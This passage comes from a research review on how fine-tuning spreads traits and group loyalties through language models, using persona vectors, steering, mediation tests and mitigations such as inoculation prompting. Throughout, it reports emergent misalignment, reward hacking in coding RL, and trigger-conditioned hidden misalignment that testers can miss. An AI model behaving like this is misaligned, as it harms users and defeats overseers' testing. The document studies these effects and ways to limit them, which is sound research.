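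All of these studies measure favour. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing resemblance. They had three models answer as 63 kinds of people from China, Slovakia and the United States, each defined by sex, age and education, and rate how important God is in the person's life from 1 to 10. They then measured how far the models' answers would have to move along that scale to match those of real respondents to the World Values Survey, scoring the gap from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible).

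| Model | Chinese respondents | Slovak respondents | US respondents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |
| Bielik-11B (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma3-12B (US) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |

No model did best on its home country, and the Chinese model, Qwen, did worst of all on Chinese people. Just over half of the Chinese respondents answered 1, but Qwen mostly answered 7 or 8 for them. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that human raters in post-training preferred answers respectful of religion. The model's size could also be responsible. Qwen3-4B has about a third of the parameters of the other two and may have made little use of the description it was given.

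The study has other weaknesses. It used one question, and Slovakia stood in for Poland, which the survey wave didn't cover. The paper also says that Gemma answered 7 for nearly everyone, which doesn't fit its score for Chinese respondents, because those answers would have produced a distance above 0.4. Because the models answered on behalf of other people, the results show how well they represent a population, not how they would answer for themselves.

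Even so, one Qwen model strongly favours China in disputes, while another is inaccurate about what Chinese people believe. This is only a hint that a model can favour a country without matching its people's outlook, because the two models differ in size and generation.

Czolgowski and Iyasele also fine-tuned two of the models on the typical answers of the groups those models had represented worst. Bielik learned from 1,180 answers by Americans, excluding all questions about religion, and its answers about God then came 17 percent closer to those of the five American groups it had trained on. This looks like a group's outlook spreading to a new topic, but part of the improvement may have come from a general drift up the scale, since the answers rose in both models whichever country they had learned from. Bielik also became more religious when answering as Chinese people, and its distance from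 them grew by half. Qwen, which learned from 1,003 answers by mostly secular Chinese men, moved further from four of its five target groups, again apparently by giving higher numbers.

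## What persona vectors can show about the cause

A model's answers rarely show whether a trait changed because the model inferred a typical member of the group or because training changed the trait directly. Researchers can use persona vectors to look for the difference inside the model.

### Building and using a persona vector

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called activations (5,120 of them in Qwen2.5-14B). This list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a persona vector is a direction in that space. Chen, Arditi, Sleight, Evans and Lindsey introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and Lambert (2026) explains it in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

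The researchers start from a short description of a trait, for example that sycophancy means excessive agreeableness and flattery. A language model turns the description into pairs of system prompts, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The model under study then writes responses under both kinds of prompt, and the researchers average its activations over the tokens of each response. Subtracting one set's average from the other's gives the vector:

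**v** = (average for responses with the trait) − (average for responses without it)

Each layer gives a different vector, and the researchers keep the one that changes the model's behaviour most.

Researchers change the model's behaviour, or "steer" it, by adding a multiple of the vector, α**v**, to the activations at every token. Lambert illustrates this with a vector for evil. At α = 0.5 the model gives slightly less ethical advice, at 1.5 it suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. A negative α suppresses the trait.

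Researchers measure a trait by projecting an activation onto the trait's persona vector, which gives a number for how far the activation lies in that direction. The shift along the vector is the change in this number after fine-tuning. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen, Arditi and colleagues found a strong correlation between this shift and how much the fine-tuned model shows the trait.

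Researchers can also use the same projection before training to find examples that are likely to shift the trait. They run the training examples through the original model and look for those whose activations differ greatly, along the vector, from the model's usual ones. This would be hard to do with Terry's examples, because a two-word reply such as "Clemson football" has very few tokens to average.

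Fine-tuning could work in much the same way as steering. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can in effect add one constant vector to a model's activations. If that vector lies along an existing persona direction, training and steering are the same operation, which would explain how training on code can change a model's answers about dinner parties. Some persona directions form very early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), a sycophancy vector from a checkpoint at 12.6 billion tokens made a finished base model measurably more sycophantic.

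### Why movement along a vector doesn't prove inference

Two vectors can overlap, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how much. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.5, training that shifts a model by 4 along the first raises its projection on the second by 4 × 0.5 = 2. This happens even if the training did not separately change the second trait and involved no group.

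This is a problem for a test that builds a vector for "a typical Southern fan" and checks whether training shifts the model along it. That vector will overlap with the vectors for the fan's supposed traits, so shifting the model along any of those also shifts it along the Southern-fan vector. The table compares two kinds of training, using invented cosines. One shifts the model by 4 along the Southern-fan vector, as the inferred-character view would predict, and the other shifts it by 4 along the gun-rights vector alone.

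| Vector | Cosine with Southern fan | Cosine with gun rights | Change if the fan vector shifts | Change if only gun rights shifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Southern fan | 1 | 0.5 | +4 | +2 |
| Support for gun rights | 0.5 | 1 | +2 | +4 |
| Liking for country music | 0.4 | 0.1 | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| Warmth | 0.3 | −0.2 | +1.2 | −0.8 |

The Southern-fan vector moves in both cases. An experimenter who measured only that vector, or only that vector and gun rights, could easily conclude that the model had inferred a Southerner when it had not. The pattern across many traits is more informative, especially if it includes a trait such as warmth, for which the two explanations predict opposite signs.

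A vector may also measure less than its name suggests. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) describes named directions as "operational readouts" and warns against treating them as psychological assessments. Its sycophancy vector barely distinguished answers that centred on disagreeing with the user from answers with no disagreement, scoring 0.57 where guessing gives 0.5. Running a fine-tuned model's answers through the original model can also miss most of the change in the fine-tuned model. One fine-tuned model had moved 0.63 standard deviations away from the Assistant when the researchers used its own activations, but only 0.06 when they ran its answers through the original model.

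A prompt can also change the angles between vectors. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, built 33 vectors in Llama 3.1 8B from pairs of opposed words such as "good" and "bad". With no system prompt, the liberal–conservative vector was almost unrelated to the good–bad one. Telling the model to respond as a liberal Democrat aligned "liberal" with "good" (a cosine of 0.39), and telling it to respond as a conservative Republican aligned "conservative" with "good" (0.47). The conservative prompt also aligned "conservative" more closely with "hard" (0.39, against 0.08 under the liberal prompt). The changes were similar across eight models, with an average correlation of 0.84. They also resembled the differences between word vectors trained on liberal and on conservative texts (0.64), so they probably reflect how the two sides write.

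A cosine measured in the original model may therefore be wrong for a model that has taken on a persona. But the changing angles might help to distinguish the two main views. If learning to favour Southern teams gives a model a Southerner's outlook, the angles between its vectors should change as they do when a prompt tells it to be a Southerner. If training only adds a constant to the activations, the angles at that layer should stay the same, because each vector is a difference between two averages and the constant cancels out. Later layers could still turn a constant shift into a change of angles, so the experimenter would need to compare the trained model with one steered along a single trait.

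### What researchers have found inside fine-tuned models

Persona vectors cover only traits that someone has thought to name. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) avoided this limit in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the full paper behind OpenAI's account of the model that suggested robbing a bank. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into separate features, and trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining text. Of its 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on wrong advice. They steered GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

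The strongest of the ten features is active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or the villain of a story. The OpenAI researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment. Subtracting it removed almost all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, but worked less well on the model trained on bad legal information. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. That activity rose noticeably when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, while misaligned answers didn't appear until 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code.

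This is some of the best evidence that fine-tuning can amplify a character the model learned in pretraining, but it doesn't show that the model switches to one complete character. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, and different training data activated different mixtures of the features. No single feature produced the same pattern of bad behaviour as any of the fine-tuned models. Such a mixture could come from several characters at once, or from separate habits of speech that often occur together.

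The same search would suit a model trained to favour a group, because it doesn't depend on the experimenter's idea of a Southerner. If a feature that responds to posts by Southern fans became more active after training on team names, even when the model was answering questions about tax, that would be hard to explain unless the model had some representation of the group.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that fine-tuning teaches a model a hidden disposition, which then governs its behaviour on every topic. They had a model answer ordinary questions about health, careers and cars in an evil character, and trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on the answers. Both became clearly misaligned, but their scores on a broad knowledge test barely changed. Training on merely incorrect advice from Wang and colleagues'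 study caused almost no misalignment but lowered the knowledge scores.

However, the evil character is already present in the training answers, so the models only had to carry it over to new topics. The experiment is therefore closer to training a model on a group's voice than to training it to favour the group. A second experiment is more useful for planning a test. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 evil answers that followed a trigger phrase and 500 ordinary answers without one, and the evil character appeared only after the trigger. A model trained on team names might likewise act like a Southerner only when sport comes up, and a test of only political questions would not detect it.

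Zhang and colleagues trained left-leaning and right-leaning copies of four small Llama and Qwen models on each of six political topics, then looked for the neurons whose activity differed most between the two. About 4.35 percent of neurons differed on all six topics (the "general" neurons), and another 0.65 percent differed on only one (the topic-specific neurons). Copying the activity of the general neurons from a right-leaning model into the original model moved its answers to the right across topics, while copying that of the topic-specific neurons mainly affected answers on their own topic.

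The researchers then froze the general neurons and repeated the right-leaning training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average shift on the topics left out of training fell from 0.63 to 0.42 on their measure. Freezing the same number of random neurons did not reduce it (0.69). Zhang and colleagues call this a 20 percent reduction, which matches the difference of 0.21 between the two scores, but the score fell by about a third. Most of the shift remained, so the spread to other topics doesn't depend on these neurons alone. The neurons also encode only a political side, so a model could use them to give consistently right-leaning answers without representing how a conservative talks or what music conservatives like.

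### Reading traits in the data

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested how much researchers can learn from persona vectors before training. They had Qwen3.6-27B write wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, then made the answers progressively more wrong. The content was harmless, such as a miscalculated sum. The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4 percent of the time after training on mildly wrong mathematics, and over 60 percent of the time after training on the most wrong version.

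The researchers ran each dataset through the original model and projected the model's activations onto eight persona vectors. The more wrong the data was, the higher it scored for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. These three traits also changed most in the models after training, so the vectors gave a good idea of which traits would change.

Persona vectors were much worse at predicting how much harm would follow. In another experiment, the researchers taught the model false versions of 12 facts from recent news, using two kinds of dataset. One came from telling the model to assert the false claim, and the other from giving it a coherent story in which that claim was true. The first kind caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but the two had similar readings on all eight vectors. After training, misalignment was greatest in models that still represented the true fact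 as true while stating the false one. Across the facts trained with the first kind of dataset, the correlation between this mismatch and misalignment was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another.

A list of Southern teams may well score high on a Southern-fan vector only because it contains Southern names, just as false statements scored high on dishonesty. A high score would then reflect the content of the data and would not show whether the model adopts a Southern fan's character.

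### Blocking the movement

Better evidence comes from blocking the model's shift along a vector and checking whether the change in behaviour disappears. If it does, the vector is said to mediate the effect. Nadaf (2026) ran the most complete test of this kind in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf contrasts an "inference" account, in which the model treats bad data as evidence about who wrote it, with an "accumulation" account, in which training happens to change directions that also affect other behaviour. These accounts resemble the two main views about favouring.

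Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the same text through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Since the text was identical, any difference in activations had to come from how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four areas, including code and sport, and found similar sets of directions in activation space each time.

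Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout training on harmful data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left them at 27.5 percent. Adding the directions to the original model, without further training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model trained without these directions also stopped giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn. Its score for that behaviour fell from 0.90 to zero. Nadaf measured both outcomes on the same alignment scale, so they are hard to separate, and the model may have become well behaved because it learned nothing. Removing the directions after training was less drastic and eliminated only 36 percent of the misalignment.

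*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a similar partial effect in a Qwen2.5 model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own persona direction after training cut misalignment from about 21 to 10 percent. Removing a random direction made no difference, nor did removing a direction taken from a model with different harmful training. This last result is some evidence against the idea that all bad data brings out the same misaligned persona.

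Nadaf's measurements of the first training step also give some support to both accounts. Insecure code pushed the model slightly harder towards misalignment than the same code with an educational purpose, as the inference account predicts. But the difference was only about 7 percent of the push the two shared, and ordinary, harmless chats pushed harder than the insecure code did. The shared push resembles the drift that Hunter and colleagues found. After full training, the effect of intent wasn't visible in the models' answers. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time.

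The only mediation test of something like favouring involves a preference for animals. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) told one copy of a model that it loved cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any visible reference to cats and trained a second copy on 10,000 of these sequences. The second copy then tended to name cats as its favourite animal. The researchers identified the direction in which training had moved its activations. When they restored the original value along that direction only, more than half of the preference disappeared. Moving an untrained copy's activations in the direction that training had moved them made it prefer cats. The experiment worked on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, and with other animals.

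So a learned preference can depend largely on one direction. Blank and colleagues didn't measure whether the models had also become more introverted or bookish, like the stereotypical cat person, so we don't know whether that direction represents "likes cats" or "is a cat person". Asking the same models a few questions about their weekends would be an easy way to start finding out.

### The mediation test for a favoured group

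Graham and colleagues left it to future work to test whether "a single latent identity mediates the effect" of their economics and music data. Nobody appears to have published such a test since, for their data or for a favoured team, party, company or country. The methods above suggest how to run one on sports teams:

1. Build a vector for the difference between a Southern and a coastal fan. Nadaf's technique would suit this, with the model processing the same neutral text after a description of each fan. Team names then can't explain the difference, and neither can the enthusiasm for sport that both fans share.
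2. Build a vector for each stereotyped trait, and measure its cosine with the group vector.
3. Train Southern, coastal and control models on team names, as in the matched-pair test.
4. Measure how far each model has moved along the group vector on questions unrelated to sport, and subtract the control's movement.
5. Restore the original value along the group vector, as Blank and colleagues did, and see how much of the change in each trait disappears.

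The last step can mislead, because removing the group vector weakens an overlapping trait even if the group played no part. Suppose training moved the model by 4 in the direction of the gun-rights vector. Because that vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the Southern-fan vector in the table, the model's projection onto the Southern-fan vector also rises by 2. Removing that movement lowers the gun-rights projection by 2 × 0.5 = 1, from 4 to 3. If training had moved the model in the direction of the Southern-fan vector instead, the whole change would disappear.

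If a group vector has a cosine of *c* with a trait, removing it removes a share *c*² of the trait's movement by overlap alone. That share is 25 percent for a cosine of 0.5 and 64 percent for a cosine of 0.8. A cosine of 0.6 would be enough to produce Nadaf's 36 percent, although answers need not change in proportion to activations. The experimenter should therefore also remove a vector that overlaps equally with gun rights but has nothing to do with the South, perhaps one for Alaskans. The result would support the idea that the model inferred a Southerner only if removing the Southern vector had a larger effect.

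The edited model must also still name Southern teams. If it does and its politics return to normal, the character explains the politics but isn't needed for the preference for those teams. If it no longer names them, the edit may have undone the training, as may have happened in Nadaf's experiment.

The group vector might move without any change in the traits. The model would then represent the kind of person who likes these teams without starting to answer like one, as in the inkblot experiment. If the traits moved and the group vector did not, that would count strongly against the inferred-character view, provided that steering with the vector makes the original model act like a Southern fan.

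Persona vectors can help find the cause only if there is a change to explain, and Terry found no clear difference between the Southern and coastal models. Graham and colleagues' country and hip-hop data would be a better start, even though they contain more than just a preference. The largest effects were in GPT-4.1, whose activations outsiders can't examine. Gemma-3 12B is open. Its average shifts were small, but its country and hip-hop versions should differ enough in the forced choices to test whether removing a country-fan vector closes the gap.

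## How far such changes spread and what limits them

A developer might want a model to favour a team without picking up its fans' politics. Researchers have measured how far trained behaviours spread and found several ways to limit this. They mostly tested these methods on unsafe advice, flattery and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), not on loyalty to a group.

### A line that predicts the spread

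Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to flatter users, on one topic at a time. In one example, a beginner asks which skateboarding tricks to try, and the reply recommends flights of stairs and no protective gear. The researchers then counted how often each model behaved in the same way on topics absent from its training, such as cooking or home repairs. The two rates roughly followed a straight line after a transformation:

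Φ⁻¹(*p*_out) = *a* + *b* × Φ⁻¹(*p*_in)

Here *p*_in is the rate on the training topic and *p*_out is the rate on another topic. The probit transform, Φ⁻¹, turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so 50 percent becomes 0. Similarly, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 90 percent about 1.28. Like log-odds, the transform stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent.

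Suppose *a* is −0.5 and *b* is 0.6 (invented numbers). If a model gives unsafe answers 50 percent of the time on the training topic, its position on the other topic is −0.5, which corresponds to unsafe answers about 31 percent of the time. If it gives them 90 percent of the time on the training topic, its position on the other topic is −0.5 + 0.6 × 1.28 = 0.27, or unsafe answers about 61 percent of the time.

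For each pair of topics, a single line fitted all five models well, explaining at least 90 percent of the variation for all 14 pairs in the main comparison. Predictions were less accurate for a model left out of the fit. The median R² (1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than guessing the model's average) was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the prediction was worse than guessing the average. OLMo-3 had an unusually low slope for medical advice after training on extreme sports, at 0.16, while the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66.

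Most training settings moved the models along the line without changing its slope much. In Qwen2.5-14B, neither switching from full training to LoRA nor varying weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, changed the slope by more than 0.13. Lower learning rates and shorter training reduced the spread mainly because the model learned less of the intended behaviour. This may also be why halving the LoRA rank in Graham and colleagues' economics experiments with Gemma reduced the left-leaning model's shift on other topics from 0.087 to 0.060.

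Mukherjee and colleagues measured the same behaviour on both topics, which is like testing whether a model trained to favour Southern teams also favours Southern universities. Stereotype transfer involves two different behaviours, such as favouring Southern teams and supporting gun rights. Nobody has shown that the relationship is linear for such a pair, so applying the result to stereotype transfer requires assuming that it is.

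If it does, the line would make the matched-pair test more informative. An experimenter could train several Southern and several coastal models for different lengths of time, then plot how often each supports gun rights against how often it names a team from its region. The slopes would be the same for both groups under drift and different under stereotype transfer. Terry trained one model of each kind, too few to estimate either slope.

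### Training only the last layers

Restricting the training to three neighbouring layers did change the slope for unsafe advice. The slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three for all ten pairs of topics. In Qwen2.5-14B, it also gave lower slopes than training the whole model, by a median of 0.28.

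A lower slope doesn't always mean less spread, as the table shows for *a* = −0.5 and two invented slopes:

| Rate on the training topic | Rate elsewhere, slope 0.6 | Rate elsewhere, slope 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 90% | 61% | 45% |
| 99% | 81% | 58% |

If *a* stays the same, the lower slope helps only above 50 percent, so Mukherjee and colleagues claim a benefit only once the model has learned the behaviour well. A model that names a Southern team almost every time would probably meet that condition.

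The models flattered users about as often on new topics as on the training topic, whichever layers the researchers trained. It isn't clear why depth matters for one behaviour and not the other. Steering the model towards unsafe advice worked best in the middle layers, and the steering slope showed no consistent trend with depth, so where steering works best doesn't explain the result.

Nobody has tried this method on a favoured group. Praise for a team or brand seems more like flattery than like dangerous medical advice, so training only the last layers might not help. This is a guess, but testing it on Terry's 99 examples would take little compute.

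### Distance from the default persona

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* deals with how changes spread from one system prompt to another, rather than from one topic to another. It proposes that the default Assistant persona influences a model's behaviour even when a prompt assigns another character. Training that changes this default should therefore affect behaviour under every prompt, but training under a prompt that evokes a very different character should have little effect elsewhere.

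The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, flattery, reward hacking and brief reasoning. They trained a separate model for each behaviour under each of 15 system prompts, which makes 120 models. The prompts ranged from "You are a helpful assistant" to descriptions of an amnesiac and an alchemist's homunculus. Before training, the researchers measured how far the model's average activations under each prompt were from those under the default prompt. Afterwards, they calculated

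narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Greater distance from the default went with greater narrowness, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. (The paper's abstract says "similarity" where its results show distance.)

The researchers also tested whether changing the distance would change the narrowness. They first trained a model under a "playful mentor" prompt to continue ordinary web text as it would by default, then taught it reward hacking under the same prompt. The model exploited tests about as often under other prompts as under the mentor prompt, with a narrowness of −0.1 points, compared with 18.5 without the first step. Making the mentor more like an angel or an amnesiac had a smaller effect.

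In Terry's examples, the model is asked for its own favourite team and, as described, is not given a character to play. On this account, the preference should therefore appear under many prompts, even when a user tells the model to be a secretary or a noir detective. The researchers tested each of the 120 models only on the behaviour it had learned, so their results don't show whether Terry's model would also change its views on guns.

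The researchers then used the idea to limit the spread. Their "persona-preserving regularisation" adds a penalty for changing what the model does by default:

loss = error on the training examples + KL(original model ‖ trained model), under the default prompt

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. When Qwen learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", a penalty on this divergence cut mentions under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 percent, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56 to 61 percent. For reward hacking in Llama, the penalty cut the rate under other prompts from 87.1 to 24.5 percent, which is still substantial. Adding the original model's own default answers to the training data worked about as well as the penalty.

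In reinforcement learning on coding problems, a version of the penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55 percent to at most 0.2 percent, and the model kept most of its accuracy gains.

The study did not test the penalty on group loyalty. The penalty would suit a shop that wants a model to recommend its own brand only under its own system prompt. It suits Terry's case less well because it trains the model to answer as before under the default prompt, so the model can't learn a new favourite team there unless the penalty questions leave out sport. The penalty also doesn't directly reduce stereotyped traits that appear under the training prompt, whereas giving the model a fuller character might weaken a stereotype everywhere.

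Confining a behaviour to certain prompts can also make it harder to find. The researchers trained Llama on risky financial advice, using a system message with a random code as the trigger. Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 60.7 percent of the time with the code and 49.3 percent under other prompts. With the penalty, it did so 61.3 percent of the time with the code and 4.6 percent under other prompts. If the shop's model had picked up a salesman's character, a tester who never used the shop's prompt could easily miss it.

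### Goblins in ChatGPT

A habit trained under one persona has spread in a released product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. Use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later traced most of it to "Nerdy", an optional personality whose prompt described a playful, nerdy mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. Its responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

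The cause was a reward meant to encourage the nerdy style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. The reward was applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

Whether this counts as wide spread depends on the measure. Suppose mentions rose from 1 to 10 percent of answers with the prompt and from 0.01 to 0.1 percent without it. OpenAI describes the spread by relative increase, and both rates rose tenfold. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* uses the gap between the final rates, which would be 9.9 points, so the habit would look almost completely confined to answers with the prompt.

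That study included goblins because of OpenAI's experience, and one of its prompts copied the opening of the Nerdy prompt. In a small model, goblin training under this prompt stayed narrow, with a gap of 61.9 points. But when the researchers first trained the model to mention goblins under its default prompt, then repeated the training under three other prompts, the average gap was 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the first round. OpenAI describes a similar process in which models wrote answers containing goblins, some of these answers became training data, and later models mentioned goblins more readily. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found many goblin mentions in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data.

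OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI also added an instruction in the coding tool Codex to suppress those words.

Mentioning goblins is a habit of speech, not a group loyalty, and OpenAI doesn't report whether ChatGPT also became nerdier in other ways. Still, the case suggests that a preference for a company's products, rewarded only in a shopping persona, could spread to the general assistant. It also suggests that the preference could grow over several generations of models if developers train new models on the output of earlier ones. A slight lean towards one brand or party would be much harder to notice than a word like "goblin", which is easy to search for.

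### Mixing in ordinary data

Developers can also dilute the training data. Graham and colleagues retrained their economics models after adding 200 ordinary questions and answers, on topics such as programming and productivity, to the 200 on economics. Of the tests of these remedies, this one comes closest to testing group loyalty, because it measured political views on topics absent from training. But the data argued for positions rather than praising a party.

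The effect was larger for the right-leaning model. Its average shift on the ten other topics shrank from about −0.20 to −0.02 and remained significant only for the environment (−0.10) and science (−0.04). The left-leaning model's average shift fell by half, from +0.20 to +0.10, and that model was still clearly to the left on all ten topics. In the matched-pair test, the group part fell from about 0.20 to 0.06.

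Graham and colleagues suggest that dilution has more effect on training that goes against GPT-4.1's existing lean to the left. If so, dilution would work best for groups whose stereotype is furthest from the Assistant, and a model trained to favour a group that shares the Assistant's politics would keep more of its shift. The results by topic don't include economics, so dilution may also have weakened the views the training was meant to teach, as a lower learning rate does.

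The change may also persist in contexts that ordinary tests don't cover. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

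The contrast was larger for insecure code. Even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time under ordinary conditions. A system prompt that asked for answers as a Python string raised this to 25 percent. Training on 10,000 harmless conversations *after* the insecure code worked better. The rate with that prompt was then 0.41 percent, still about ten times the rate without it.

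In the experiment by Su and colleagues, the evil character appeared only after a trigger phrase. If favouring works in a similar way, a model trained on mixed data might act like a Southerner only when sport comes up. An experimenter who used mixed data should therefore ask each political question both on its own and after a few questions about football, and do the same with the control model.

### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

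In inoculation prompting, the training prompt asks for the trait that the developer doesn't want. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated this by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When the researchers instead began every training example with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" and removed the prompt after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

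The proposed explanation is that the prompt already makes Spanish likely, so the examples put less pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general. The wording also matters, since a prompt that mentioned the insecure code's flaws reduced emergent misalignment, but a similar prompt that didn't mention them did not.

One of their tests resembles training a model to favour a group. They trained models on the unpopular tastes from Woodruff's earlier experiment and began each example with "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without that prompt, the models still expressed unpopular tastes but were much less misaligned. A developer who wanted a model to like Clemson without changing its politics would want the same kind of result.

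Tan and colleagues think that without the prompt, the model perceives malicious intent in the tastes, and that the prompt explains this intent away. Their explanation fits the inferred-character view well, but the result doesn't require that view. If the prompt activates a "malice" direction by itself, training should strengthen that direction less, whether or not the model infers anything about a speaker.

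A developer training a model to favour a team would need to choose the prompt carefully. "You are a Southern sports fan" calls for both the loyalty and the politics, so the model might lose both when the prompt is removed, as it lost its Spanish. "You hold conservative views" calls for only the unwanted politics, but it would work only if conservatism helps to explain the team names. The developer would also need to know in advance which stereotyped traits to name.

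The prompt must also bring out the trait before training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts worked better when they brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly. But according to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts asking for bad advice often failed to produce any, perhaps because the models refused. Political views should be fairly easy to bring out, since telling GPT-4o that it was a Republican changed its answers a great deal. Subtler traits may be harder, such as the inkblot associations that barely changed with the party in the prompt.

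A group's name might be enough to prevent a model from learning a trait it associates with that group. Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model that "Bob" answers in Spanish and "Alice" in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as "You always speak in Spanish" at preventing the model from learning to answer in Spanish. "You are Alice" was less effective at preventing it from learning to answer in capitals, so a learned association doesn't guarantee success.

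Inoculation can also leave a model with a character that only certain prompts bring out. Dubiński and colleagues tried inoculation on the 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, which are much closer to an inferred character than wrong answers or bad code are. In this version of the data, the answers shared an unusual format and came with 3,000 ordinary examples. GPT-4.1 trained on this data without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31 percent of the time when asked for its name in that format.

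Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten copies with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them almost never made the claim without a system prompt, but made it nearly every time with the training prompt. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the claim back in some copies, up to 90 percent of the time, and so did the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

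A more specific training prompt, which asked for answers that a well-known 20th-century person might have given, worked better. It suppressed the claim in every copy of the model, and only very similar prompts brought it back. This suggests that when training a model to favour a team, it may help to name the unwanted trait precisely in the training prompt, then test the model with similar prompts, including the negation of the training prompt.

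Inoculation was also less effective in the reinforcement learning experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. It left reward hacking at 23 to 45 percent, depending on the prompt, and lost most of the gain in accuracy.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a refinement intended to narrow the range of prompts that bring the trait back. Only examples that show the unwanted trait get the inoculation prompt. Clean examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements or instructions to do the opposite, so the model can learn not to show the trait in response to them. This requires telling the two kinds of example apart, but in Terry's data every example is just the name of a team, and none shows more of a Southerner's politics than another.
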